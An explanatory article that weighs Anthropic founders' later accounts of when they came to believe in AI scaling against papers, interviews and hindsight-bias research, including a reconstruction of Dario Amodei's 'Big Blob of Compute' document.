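# Anthropic leaders' accounts of their early belief in AI scaling, and what the record shows

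## What does it mean to have believed early that scaling would work?

Anthropic is an American company that makes Claude, a family of AI systems that read and write text. Former staff of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in January 2021. Several of them, especially the chief executive, Dario Amodei, say they foresaw the progress of the 2020s well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They expected AI systems to keep improving if developers made them larger and trained them on more data with more computing power, which researchers call scaling. "Scaling works" can mean several different things, so judging how early and how firmly the founders believed it takes some knowledge of how developers train these systems.

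### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives every possible next word a probability. For example, a recipe might say "Boil the pasta for ten", with "minutes" as the next word. The training program checks how probable the model made "minutes", then slightly changes the numbers inside the model so that "minutes" becomes more likely after words like these. It repeats this over billions of words of text.

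A model's parameters are the numbers that training changes, and its size is how many parameters it has. The data is the text the model is trained on, and compute is the amount of calculation that training takes.

Loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. For a single word, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model that gave each token the same chance would have a loss of about 10.8. If the next word in a recipe is "minutes" and training raises its probability to 20 per cent, the loss on that word drops to 1.6, and at 60 per cent it is 0.5. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text kept out of the training data. The average can never reach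 zero because some words can't be predicted with certainty, such as whether a recipe will call for eight minutes or ten.

Training compute grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so a developer who wants ten times as much of both must pay for a hundred times the compute. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) count about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token: two to make the prediction and four to calculate the corrections. The total is roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, on the order of a hundred times what GPT-2 had needed the year before.

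All of this is pretraining, the first and largest stage. Developers can then use reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by reward. For example, someone asks the model how long to boil pasta, a person or a program scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a 2023 podcast interview, Amodei told Patel that next-word prediction needs no design work, because the right answer is already in the text, whereas with RL somebody has to decide what to reward.

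Amodei also explained why a task as simple as predicting text could teach a model so much. To continue "two plus two equals", a model has to get the sum right. To continue a story in which Chuck takes away an object while Mary is out of the room, it has to keep track of what Mary believes. Enough text contains enough of these small tests that better prediction ought to bring wider ability, though people disagree about this last step.

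### Four claims inside one phrase

Patel opened the interview by telling Amodei that he had "seen scaling coming for years". The compliment combines four claims, and a person can believe some of them without believing the others.

*The loss claim* is that loss keeps falling by a predictable amount as parameters, data and compute grow together. It is the narrowest of the four claims and by far the best measured. Kaplan and colleagues expressed it in formulas, the scaling laws, under which doubling a model's parameters cuts its loss by about 5%, given enough data. Amodei compares this to a bucket and water, where a bigger bucket helps only if there is more water to pour in. He told Patel that nobody has a satisfying explanation of why the trend is so smooth. Even this claim was contentious in 2020. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, a strong advocate of scaling, admitted in *The Scaling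 Hypothesis* (2020) to having thought that the curves had begun to bend and that models beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. Brown and colleagues also noted a possible slight bend in GPT-3's curve.

*The abilities claim* is that useful skills keep appearing as loss falls. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any one skill affects only a tiny part of it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares loss to seasonal averages and specific skills to daily weather. Its clearest example is three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of the sums right, the 13-billion model got 8 per cent, and the 175-billion model got 80 per cent. The loss curve was smooth and did not show where that jump would come. Amodei told Patel that such jumps may be less sudden than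 they look, because the probability of the correct sum may climb from one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model prints it. Even so, he called specific abilities "very hard to predict".

*The human-level claim* is that the trend continues to general intelligence. This is the scaling hypothesis, which Branwen described as the view that intelligence is simple neural units and learning algorithms, applied to varied experience at a scale nobody had yet reached. It is a conjecture, and it could be false even if the loss claim held perfectly. Amodei told Patel how that could happen. Average loss rewards a model for getting common words right, and the rare words that matter most in, say, expert programming might have little effect on it. He thought this unlikely. He also said that the human range had turned out to be much wider than he would have guessed, with models reaching it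 at different times for different tasks. Because there is no single threshold for "human level", a forecast of it needs a definition before anyone can score it.

*The timing claim* is that all this happens soon. It depends as much on money, chips and competitors' behaviour as on the models themselves. Branwen, for example, believed in the scaling hypothesis but misjudged the reaction to it. He thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would lead many organisations to change their approach, let alone start an arms race. Less than two years later, Ganguli and colleagues listed about ten large models from companies in several countries and wrote that many institutions had begun building them.

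These distinctions appear in the Ganguli paper, which came out nine months before ChatGPT. All eight of Anthropic's founders, on the widest count, co-wrote it. The paper treats predictable loss and unpredictable abilities as separate properties, and it bases the business case for large models mostly on predictable loss. Scaling laws "de-risk investments", even though a developer cannot know in advance what the product will be able to do. So when a founder says they believed in scaling, it is fair to ask which claim they mean. A 2020 graph of falling loss is good evidence that they believed loss would fall predictably, but almost no evidence of what they believed about timing.

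### The people

The prospectus for Anthropic's 2026 stock market listing names seven co-founders. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, found the eighth in a footnote, which describes Mann as "often referred to as a co-founder" and as part of the company since January 2021. The Amodeis' earlier job titles come from Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm. Information about who did what on GPT-3 comes from the list of contributions that Brown and colleagues printed with their paper.

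- Dario Amodei, chief executive, worked on speech recognition at the Chinese search company Baidu, then at Google, and became vice-president of research at OpenAI. He designed and led the GPT-3 research.
- Daniela Amodei, president, is his sister. She was OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy.
- Jared Kaplan, chief science officer, was a physicist at Johns Hopkins University who also worked with OpenAI. With McCandlish he led the research on scaling laws.
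- Sam McCandlish, chief architect, was a researcher at OpenAI and led the analysis of scaling for GPT-3.
- Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, helped build and train the model at OpenAI.
- Chris Olah worked at Google Brain and then, according to NeuronFeed's *Chris Olah*, led OpenAI's research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network.
- Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, led the analysis of GPT-3's ethical impacts at OpenAI.
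- Ben Mann helped build GPT-3 at OpenAI and gathered and filtered its training text.

Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Dario Amodei co-wrote both the scaling-law paper and the GPT-3 paper. Daniela Amodei and Olah co-wrote neither, so the papers provide no evidence of what either of them expected in 2020.

The siblings and several colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020. Fortune (2025) put this down partly to a worry that the company was becoming too commercial and neglecting safety research. The dates that matter most are these:

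| Date | Event | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Dario Amodei starts in AI, on speech recognition at Baidu | His later account |
| December 2015 | OpenAI opens | Public announcement |
| 2016 | Amodei, now at Google, co-writes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Paper |
| 2017 | Google researchers publish the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models | Paper |
| 2017 | Amodei writes his internal Big Blob of Compute document, on the few factors that decide AI progress | His later account |
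| 2018 | Amodei and a co-author publish *AI and Compute*, on the growth of training compute; OpenAI releases GPT-1, with about 100 million parameters | Publications |
| 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters | Publication |
| January 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues publish the scaling laws | Paper |
| May 2020 | OpenAI announces GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters | Paper |
| Late 2020 to January 2021 | The group leaves OpenAI and founds Anthropic | Press reports, prospectus |
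| 2022 | Anthropic holds back an early Claude; OpenAI releases ChatGPT in November | Company statements |
| March 2023 | Anthropic publishes *Core Views on AI Safety* and releases Claude | Company documents |

### Recollection and record

The table mixes recollections, which are statements about an earlier belief made after the outcome was known, with contemporaneous records, such as papers, interviews, messages and company documents from the time. Recollections are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to remember having expected an outcome more than one did. The founders also stand to gain from a reputation for foresight. The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026) valued each of the seven founders' shares at more than $20 billion after the listing. Their memories may still be accurate, but these are reasons to check them against contemporaneous records.

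In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) begins his account of late 2022 and early 2023 with caveats that chief executives rarely give at the start of interviews. He says he wrote very little down at the time, gives the gist of conversations rather than the exact words, and remembers emotional moments best.

A recollection of an early belief can be wrong about the belief's date, content or strength, and it helps to check these separately. In a later conversation with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, for example, Amodei said he wrote the Big Blob document in 2017, when GPT-1 "had just come out", but OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. One of the two details is wrong, or at least imprecise, though an error of a year would not change the document's content.

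For content, the question is whether the earlier statement makes the same claim as the later one. The GPT-3 paper credits Kaplan and McCandlish with having "initially predicted" that a giant language model would show continued gains. That credit is itself a recollection, though a fresh one, because it was written after the results were known. But four months earlier Kaplan and colleagues had written, "We expect that larger language models will perform better", which supports the credit. The sentence supports the loss claim and perhaps a little of the abilities claim, but it doesn't mention human-level ability or dates. It also doesn't show when the two men first held the view, since they may have formed it well before publication.

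The strength of a belief is the hardest part to check, and the record is biased. Scientists tend to understate their confidence when writing for other scientists, while companies tend to overstate theirs when writing for investors. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" concludes that very large language models "may be an important ingredient" in general language systems, which doesn't show whether Dario Amodei privately thought the chance was 30 per cent or 90. The frankest documents are internal, and outsiders see them only if someone publishes them or they come out in a court case. Where no record exists, a recollection is unconfirmed, but that is far from being refuted.

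## When do Anthropic's leaders say they became convinced, and how reliable are such memories?

In at least five long interviews since ChatGPT appeared, Dario Amodei has dated his belief in scaling to various times between 2014 and 2020. In August 2023 he told Patel that he had formed his view "gradually from 2014 to 2017". A month later, in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), he told Midha, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and an audience of start-up founders that "the moment was actually GPT-2 in 2019". In November 2024 he gave the earlier dates again to the podcaster Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, he said that he and his future co-founders had been among the first to recognise scaling, in 2019 and 2020 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). In February 2026 he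 told Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, that he still held the hypothesis he had held in 2017, but that in 2019 he had thought it had an even chance of being right.

Seven of Anthropic's co-founders compared memories in *Building Anthropic*, a film the company released in December 2024. The interview site CEOInterviews.AI names the seven in its profile *Tom Brown*, and Ben Mann is not among them. Mann gave his account on a podcast in July 2025, transcribed as *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025). Kaplan gave his to an audience of would-be company founders in *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI* (2025). Clark talked to the newsletter Big Technology (2025) for a profile of Amodei. InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder* is a machine transcript of Brown's interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator.

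The table lists these statements in the order people made them. Its last column uses the four claims that make up "scaling works": loss, abilities, human level and timing.

| Told in | Speaker | Venue | Date given for the belief | Claims covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Dario Amodei | Podcast with Patel | Gradually, 2014 to 2017 | Abilities |
| September 2023 | Dario Amodei | Investor's event, Amodei and Midha | GPT-2, 2019 | Abilities |
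| November 2024 | Dario Amodei | Podcast with Fridman | 2014 to 2017; for language, 2017 | Abilities, leaning towards human-level |
| December 2024 | Jack Clark | Film by Anthropic | 2014 to 2016 | Abilities |
| December 2024 | Tom Brown | Film by Anthropic | "Some evidence" from 2015 to 2017 | Human-level, as a possibility |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei | Think-tank event, CFR | 2019 and 2020, as a group | Loss, abilities, timing |
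| June 2025 | Jared Kaplan | Talk, Kaplan | 2019 | Loss, abilities |
| July 2025 | Ben Mann | Podcast, *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* | GPT-2, 2019 | Human-level |
| Mid-2025 | Jack Clark | Profile, Big Technology | By Anthropic's first year, 2021 | Abilities |
| August 2025 | Tom Brown | Interview, InfoCaptor | On seeing the scaling-law graph, about 2019 | Loss, abilities |
| February 2026 | Dario Amodei | Podcast with Patel | Hypothesis since 2017, even odds in 2019 | Human-level |

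The film's transcripts don't name the speakers, but Clark can be identified because he mentions his years as a journalist, and Brown because he describes the same six months of indecision that he later described to Y Combinator. Daniela Amodei says in the film that she joined OpenAI because it was a non-profit with a lofty mission and needed management help. She does not say when or whether she came to believe in scaling.

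Only one of the statements covers timing in any detail. Amodei told the CFR audience that in 2019 he and his colleagues "had these predictions" about the next five years. He said they expected models to earn billions of dollars, help people write code and know as much as human beings do. This is the boldest of the recollections and the easiest to check, since someone would probably have recorded such specific predictions in an email or a memo.

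### From speech recognition to language

Amodei came to AI from physics and biology. As a student he had read Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who forecast human-level machines. He told Patel that AI had seemed far away to him around 2005. He told Midha, the investor, that he had felt AI "was really going to go somewhere". Both accounts can be true, but the second makes him sound more far-sighted.

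Amodei told both interviewers that he changed his mind because of AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. In November 2014 he joined a team that Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, was building at Baidu with a budget of $100 million. The team had been unsure about an applicant from biology. Greg Diamos, an early member, told Big Technology that he read some code Amodei had written at Stanford and urged the others to hire him.

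The assignment was to build the best speech recogniser they could, with plenty of recordings and chips. Amodei told Patel that this was lucky, because it made scaling easy to notice. A young academic has to invent something clever and new, and doubling the size of last month's network wouldn't count. Amodei described his work as fiddling with dials. He added layers to a recurrent network, which processes a recording step by step and carries a memory forward. He trained it for longer and watched how long it took to overfit, which is when a model starts memorising its training examples and does worse on new ones. He also used more recordings and repeated each one fewer times. Each change helped in a consistent way.

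Dario Amodei told Fridman that he "didn't measure things precisely in those days", and that he and his colleagues had an informal sense that more data, more compute and more training gave better results. He described "very smooth trends" to Big Technology, whose profile mentions a speech-recognition paper from his team that tied performance to model size, so the team was measuring at least some of this. But the description he gave Fridman is more modest, and it fits a newcomer who, by his own account, thought the pattern might be specific to speech recognition.

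Two other people back up parts of Amodei's story. Diamos called the discovery the most significant he had ever seen, which also suggests that it belonged to a team and not to one man. Clark said in Anthropic's film that, while still a journalist, he used to print out AI papers and take them home, including Amodei's from Baidu, and thought that "something completely crazy is happening here". Both men were speaking a decade later, so their memories are open to the same doubts as Amodei's, though Clark's has some support because he quit his job as a reporter in 2016 to work in AI.

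The next step came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Amodei told Patel that they met just before OpenAI started in 2015, and that one of the first things Sutskever said to him was "The models, they just want to learn." Amodei compared the remark to a Zen koan. He took it to mean that a network will improve without much further cleverness if developers supply good data, make it large enough and avoid numerical mistakes in training. He also learned from it that someone else had seen the same pattern outside speech recognition. Big Technology reports that both men attended a dinner in Menlo Park before OpenAI's founding, so they probably did meet at about that time.

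Amodei then looked for the pattern elsewhere and saw it in OpenAI's work on the video game Dota and in robotics, which many researchers took for a counterexample because robots produce so little data. He told Patel that within the data they had, the trend was the same. He said others missed it because they were looking "vertically instead of horizontally". A roboticist trying to fix the robot, he argued, might take a shortage of data as proof that scaling fails. He could not say why he saw it differently, and allowed that it "may just have been random".

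GPT-1 convinced Amodei about language, the last area where he came to believe in scaling. Until then he had believed only in the abstract that predicting text was a rich enough task to scale. Alec Radford, who built GPT-1 at OpenAI, showed that a model trained only to predict text could learn other tasks with a little extra training (fine-tuning). Amodei called this "sort of halfway to everywhere". He told Fridman that he saw these results in 2017, although OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. GPT-1 uses the Transformer design, which dates from June 2017, so any results he saw in 2017 must have been internal ones from the second half of the year. This is possible, since he was working at OpenAI at the time.

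### Do the dates contradict one another?

Most of Amodei's accounts don't conflict, because the interviewers asked him different questions. Patel asked how far back his views went, which invites the earliest honest answer. Midha asked what had made him so confident late in his five years at OpenAI, when the team was publishing its first scaling experiments, so an answer about Baidu would not have addressed the question. Michael Froman, who chaired the CFR event, asked why Amodei had left OpenAI, so Amodei began with the period just before he left and the group that left with him.

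On this reading, the dates mark stages. Amodei noticed a pattern in speech recognition in 2014 and 2015, came to think over the next two years that it was general, and decided in 2017 or 2018 that language was the place to exploit it. In 2019 and 2020 he and his colleagues measured it. The co-founders' dates fit this last stage best. Kaplan said that friends kept telling him AI was becoming a big deal and that he "was really skeptical", since people had worked on it for fifty years with little to show. He then asked how big the data should be if big data matters, which he calls the dumbest possible question. The answer was a trend as exact as those in physics or astronomy, which gave him and his colleagues "a lot of conviction". In the film by Anthropic, Amodei says that he never really pitched AI to Kaplan and just kept showing him results until he agreed.

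Brown had thought since about 2014 that somebody might build transformative AI in his lifetime, but he says he did not work on scaling until he saw the straight line on the scaling-law graph. He had never seen a trend hold over a trillionfold range, and it made him move all his work to scaling. He credits Amodei with seeing the trend first. Mann dates his change of mind to GPT-2's release in 2019, when he thought, "Oh, this is how we're going to get to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work).

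Amodei's accounts do not fully agree. In 2026 he spoke to Patel of the time "when I first saw the scaling back in 2019", which taken literally leaves out the scaling he saw at Baidu. He presumably meant the measured scaling of language models. His accounts of how strongly he believed in scaling are harder to reconcile. He told Fridman that he "really got conviction" at some point between 2014 and 2017 that larger models would manage a very wide range of mental tasks. If he was convinced by 2017, it is odd that he was undecided in 2019.

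Amodei told the CFR audience that he could not overemphasise how unlikely the scaling hypothesis had seemed. Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* supports him. It describes how GPT-3 improved without the diminishing returns many people had expected, "to the surprise of most", Branwen included. But Amodei also said at the CFR event that OpenAI's leadership had been broadly on board with the hypothesis, and he told Fridman that Sutskever might have been the first to hold it.

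### An even bet in 2019

Amodei's latest statement is the most useful one about how strongly he believed in scaling. Speaking to Patel in February 2026 about his reaction to the 2019 results, he said, "This was a 50/50 thing." He recalled telling people at the time that it was much more likely than anyone supposed, by which he meant perhaps a 50 per cent chance.

He did not say what the 50 per cent chance referred to. But he was answering a question about how soon AI would match people, and he went straight on to say that he now gives 90 per cent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, his phrase for large numbers of AI systems that each work at the level of a Nobel Prize winner. The 50 per cent therefore seems to refer to AI matching people. That would remove part of the conflict with what he told Midha when discussing the same year, that next-word prediction was so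 rich a task that "it just absolutely has to work". He could have been nearly sure that bigger language models would keep getting better and undecided about whether they would ever match people.

A less charitable reading is that the account of 2019 he gave in front of an investor was much more confident than the one he gave more than two years later. Some of his other memories support the more hesitant version. He told Fridman that when he first heard the experts' objections to scaling, he thought he was probably the one who was wrong. In the film by Anthropic, he described people who "suspected" but "didn't really bet on it", and who asked themselves how they could be right when everyone else was wrong. He said people start to bet only after watching the consensus collapse several times. Brown was more cautious still. He recalled that there was some evidence AI might become a big deal and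 "a lot of evidence against it", and compared himself and his colleagues to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who at first doubted that an atomic bomb was practical.

The other statement that tempers the story dates from August 2023. Patel remarked that in 2018 he would have taken a description of Claude 2 for a description of human-level intelligence, yet the model clearly fell short of that. Amodei replied that this was an area where he "was not prescient". When he first looked at GPT-3 in 2020, it seemed to him to have grasped the essence of language, and he was unsure how much further it needed to grow. He never doubted that more scale would help, but he was unsure whether it was the best use of compute. He thought a developer should perhaps take a model of that size and spend as much on RL as on pretraining. Pretraining kept producing gains, and he was surprised at how much further there was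 to go.

GPT-3 also surprised him in a happier way. He told Midha that he was really surprised by its ability to write simple Python programs. Python made up between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the text the team had scraped from the web, and nobody had tried to select it. He concluded that, with more compute and more code in the training data, it was only a matter of time before the models became very good at reasoning. He would have been less surprised in 2020 if he had already expected this ability in 2019. So his belief seems to have still been growing in the year he helped to found Anthropic, and at least the claim about abilities owed something to what GPT-3 could do.

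### What experiments on remembered forecasts have found

Psychologists have studied this kind of memory for fifty years. The classic experiment is Fischhoff and Beyth's *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975). Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, they asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the United States opening a permanent diplomatic mission in Peking. After the trip, without warning, they asked the same students to recall their estimates, or reconstruct them if they had forgotten, and to say which events they thought had happened.

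About three-quarters of the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Among those who answered three to six months after making their forecast, 84 per cent did so. For events they believed had not happened, a smaller majority remembered giving lower probabilities than they had. The students had no reason to lie, and the researchers had their written answers.

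Later work confirms the effect and shows that it is moderate. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The Hindsight Bias*, pooled 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and giving a higher estimate, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found a difference of 0.39 standard deviations, about the same size on a different scale. If estimates follow a bell curve, the typical person who knows the outcome gives a higher figure than about 65 per cent of those who don't.

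Hindsight bias pushes remembered confidence towards what happened, so the recollections of Anthropic's founders are more likely to overstate their early confidence than to understate it. Amodei's 50 per cent is therefore better read as a ceiling, and his real estimate in 2019 may have been lower. He also remembers having wondered about RL. By August 2023 he thought that more pretraining had been the better choice, so hindsight bias should have made him forget that doubt or remember it as smaller. He reported it anyway, which makes it one of the more believable things he has said about 2020.

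A bias of 0.39 standard deviations can turn "quite possible" into "probable". It is much less likely to create a belief that wasn't there, and Amodei's belief has outside support, since he had co-written papers on the subject by 2020. The experiments are an imperfect guide to his case, though. The students had to remember for weeks or months, while Amodei was looking back between three and twelve years. He has also told the story often, and parts of it have become fixed. He used the phrase "beginner's luck" about Baidu to both Patel and Fridman, fifteen months apart. His five accounts match, but they don't corroborate one another because they all come from him. The experiments also tested how strongly people remember having believed something, so they offer little guidance on whether he has the year right.

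*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) separates misremembering one's own forecast from two related errors: thinking that the outcome was bound to happen, and thinking that one could have foreseen it. It is easier to make the last two without saying anything false about the past. Clark came close to calling the outcome bound to happen when he told Big Technology how "inevitable so much of it felt to people on the inside" in Anthropic's first year, because they had done the scaling laws and could see the models getting good. Brown, remembering the same months, said that "we didn't seem like we were going to be successful at all". Clark was talking about the technology and Brown about the company, so they may both be right, but someone who heard only Clark would get a very different picture of 2021.

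Amodei's claims about his early confidence did not grow along with Anthropic. Between September 2023 and February 2026, the company's annual revenue rose from under $100 million to billions, while his account of his confidence in 2019 went from "has to work" to a coin toss. This is only weak evidence against the idea that success steadily inflated the founders' memories, because even the first account came nine months after ChatGPT's release. The comparison does suggest that audience and question shaped these statements at least as much as the passage of time.

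### Who gains from the story

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google and one of Anthropic's first investors, told Big Technology that there is "essentially no data" on a company so young, which has no known revenue, market or product. An investor has to judge the people, and Schmidt chose to back Amodei as a brilliant scientist. For an investor in that position, evidence that the founders had correctly predicted the last decade is about the best available. According to the same profile, Amodei's pitch was that Anthropic had the talent to build leading models at a tenth of the cost, and by mid-2025 he had raised nearly $20 billion.

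The clearest case of a remembered financial forecast comes from a June 2026 interview, Bloomberg's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Amodei said he had been watching a smooth line on a graph and had concluded that Anthropic would probably lead AI companies in revenue and valuation "sometime around this time". He did not say when he had made the forecast or whom he had told. Four months after the interview, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026) to offer shares to the public.

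Other statements do not fit easily with it. In the same interview he said that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in a year, a little under 1.8 times a quarter, and that revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, so growth evidently did not follow the line on the graph. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, quotes him saying of the company's beginnings that "we didn't have any idea about how we would make money". So he must have made the forecast of leadership some time after the founding, or else it was a much looser hunch than it sounds.

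Outsiders have noticed the repetition. In the essay *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who follows the AI companies closely, describes much of the filing as Anthropic "playing the hits" for investors. Froman raised a broader suspicion at the CFR event, telling Amodei that a cynic would call the company's talk of its mission marketing. Amodei began his answer with the history of scaling. In his account, the early belief in scaling made safety urgent, so the story of foresight and the story of the mission support each other.

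Much of what the founders say does them no commercial good, which counts in favour of their accounts. Kaplan tells audiences that he was a sceptic until the data convinced him, and Brown says that he came to scaling through someone else's graph. Amodei told Patel that his theoretical pictures of the future had been "wrong about most things", and told Fridman that Sutskever may have been first. Lawyers give extra weight to statements that hurt the speaker, because people seldom invent them.

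These admissions carried little risk, however. By 2026 Anthropic was worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so one of its leaders could safely say that he had once given its central idea even odds, especially when he added that everyone else had rated it lower. The remark about being wrong on most things came with the claim that being right about 10 per cent puts a person well ahead of the rest. Admitting uncertainty can even help sales, because it suits a company known for safety, and Kahn reports that Anthropic's emphasis on safety helps it win large business customers.

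The doubt about RL is harder to explain away, mainly because of when Amodei voiced it. In August 2023, he was admitting that he had misjudged where the next gains would come from. Developers have since found that RL improves with scale much as pretraining does, and Amodei told Patel in 2026 that Anthropic sees this across a wide variety of tasks. If he shared the same memory for the first time now, it would sound like another early insight.

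## What did the Big Blob of Compute document say, and when was it written?

The oldest evidence Amodei offers for his belief is a paper he wrote for colleagues at OpenAI, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". His descriptions of it in interviews are the only source for its contents. In August 2023 he told Patel that he had still not made it public and "probably should for historical reasons", though he doubted it would tell anyone anything new. In February 2026 he described it to Patel again, apparently from memory, since he said only that he thought he had listed seven factors.

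No copy seems to have surfaced anywhere else. The spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI put many of the company's early emails and messages on the public record, but the document does not appear to be among them. No colleague seems to have described its contents in public either, so there is no other account to check Amodei's against.

His working habits may explain this. In August 2026, three reporters at The Information, a technology news site, wrote in their profile *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* that at OpenAI he often wrote memos in his San Francisco apartment on a computer with no network connection, then handed colleagues printed copies instead of sharing a Google document. According to a newsletter from The Information that week, he did this to prevent remote hacking. A printed memo has no link to forward and no editing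 history, and a lawyer searching a company's email would probably miss it. But the reporters don't say that the Big Blob document was one of these memos, and Amodei could release the text himself if he still has it.

### The seven factors

Amodei summarized the hypothesis to Patel in 2026, saying "all the cleverness, all the techniques" matter very little and only a few things matter a lot. He listed those things briefly, with few examples.

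The document's first item was *raw compute*. A single chip doing 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 95 years to do the 3 × 10²³ operations it took to train GPT-3. A thousand such chips working perfectly together would need five weeks. A developer without that many chips has to make the model smaller or train it on less text.

*Quantity of data* came next. Amodei told Fridman that training is like a chemical reaction whose ingredients are the size of the network, the training time and the data. If one runs out, the reaction stops. If the developer with a thousand chips had only ten novels, or about a million words, using GPT-3's compute to train a model of GPT-3's size would mean going through the novels more than 200,000 times. The model would overfit long before the end.

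The third factor was *quality and breadth of data*. Amodei recalled that GPT-1 learned from about a billion words of fiction, which he thought was fan fiction, and that getting better at fiction did not make it much better at other kinds of text. For GPT-2, his team collected web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, and the model began to generalise. Given a list of houses with their floor areas and prices, it could continue the pattern, a crude form of statistical regression, even though it had never seen that exact task.

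*Length of training* overlaps with raw compute, because a run's compute is the speed of its chips multiplied by the time they work. Amodei may have listed it separately because he had varied it separately at Baidu. After a day of training, a model might have learned that a unit of time follows "simmer for two", but not that a stew takes hours and a sauce takes minutes. A developer who stopped the run then, without noticing that the loss was still falling, could mistake this for the limit of the method.

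The fifth factor was *an objective that can "scale to the moon"*. The objective is whatever training rewards. A network that learns only to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable can't improve with more compute once it sorts them all correctly. Next-word prediction allows improvement for far longer, because there is always a harder passage to predict. Amodei also counted RL, whether the reward is objective, as in mathematics and coding, or comes from people's judgements. He gave Fridman the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that started out knowing nothing about the board game Go and learned to beat humans by playing against itself. Its opponent improved as fast as it did, so the task never became too easy.

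Amodei described the last two factors together as *normalisation or conditioning*, the numerical adjustments that let compute flow smoothly through the network. Normalisation means rescaling the numbers that pass from one layer to the next so that they stay in a sensible range. If each of a hundred layers made its signal 10 per cent larger, the final signal would be nearly 14,000 times too big. If each made it 10 per cent smaller, almost nothing would be left. Either fault would have little effect in a network of five layers, so a developer might discover the problem only when scaling up.

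Conditioning concerns how evenly the loss responds to different parameters. If the loss curves a thousand times more sharply along one parameter than another, training has to take steps small enough not to overshoot on the sharp one, and each step then covers only about a thousandth of the remaining distance on the other. Amodei told Patel that this is why Adam, which adjusts the step for each parameter separately, beats plain gradient descent. He also told Fridman that numerical problems had sometimes made progress appear to level off, until someone fixed them and progress resumed.

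### Two versions of the list

The list Amodei gave in August 2023 was slightly different.

| Factor | August 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes | Yes |
| Model size | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Quantity of data | Yes | Yes |
| Quality of data | Yes | Yes, and it must be broad |
| Length of training | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Objective | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetries | Yes | Not mentioned |
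| Conditioning | Yes | Yes, with normalisation |
| One he had forgotten | "Similar to things like this" | |

The 2023 version adds up to seven only if compute and model size count as one item, which fits his remark that there were four core factors and three others. He also told Patel that the number was never the point and could as easily have been five or nine. Compute, quantity of data, quality of data, the objective and conditioning appear in both versions, so it is reasonable to think they were in the document. Normalisation may be the factor he had forgotten in 2023.

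The biggest change is the loss of symmetries, because they covered the design of the network. Amodei argued that a network should build in the regularities of its data. A convolutional network, which is designed for images, treats a cat in the left corner like a cat in the right corner, so it doesn't have to learn about cats separately for each position. The recurrent networks he had used at Baidu handle time in a similar way, but they struggle to look back over a long passage. The Transformer can look back over the whole passage.

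Patel had asked whether the blob idea gave too little credit to inventions like the Transformer, since the older networks would never have produced Claude 2, however large developers made them. Amodei replied that such inventions remove obstacles and let the compute do what it could have done anyway. This preserves the hypothesis but makes it harder to test, because any new technique that works can then be described as removing an obstacle.

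In 2023 Amodei said only that the quality of the data matters, but in 2026 he said that the data "needs to be a broad distribution", and explained this with what happened between GPT-1 and GPT-2. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, so a document from 2017 could not have drawn on that result. He may have expected it, or he may have mixed what he later learned from GPT-2 into his memory of the document.

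### Dating the document

Amodei's date of 2017 conflicts with his remark that GPT-1 "had just come out", because OpenAI published it in June 2018. He said that "The Bitter Lesson", an essay the computer scientist Richard Sutton posted in March 2019, came a couple of years after the document. In 2023 he could not remember whether the Transformer paper, published in June 2017, had appeared when he wrote the document. It "might have been just before" or "just after", he said.

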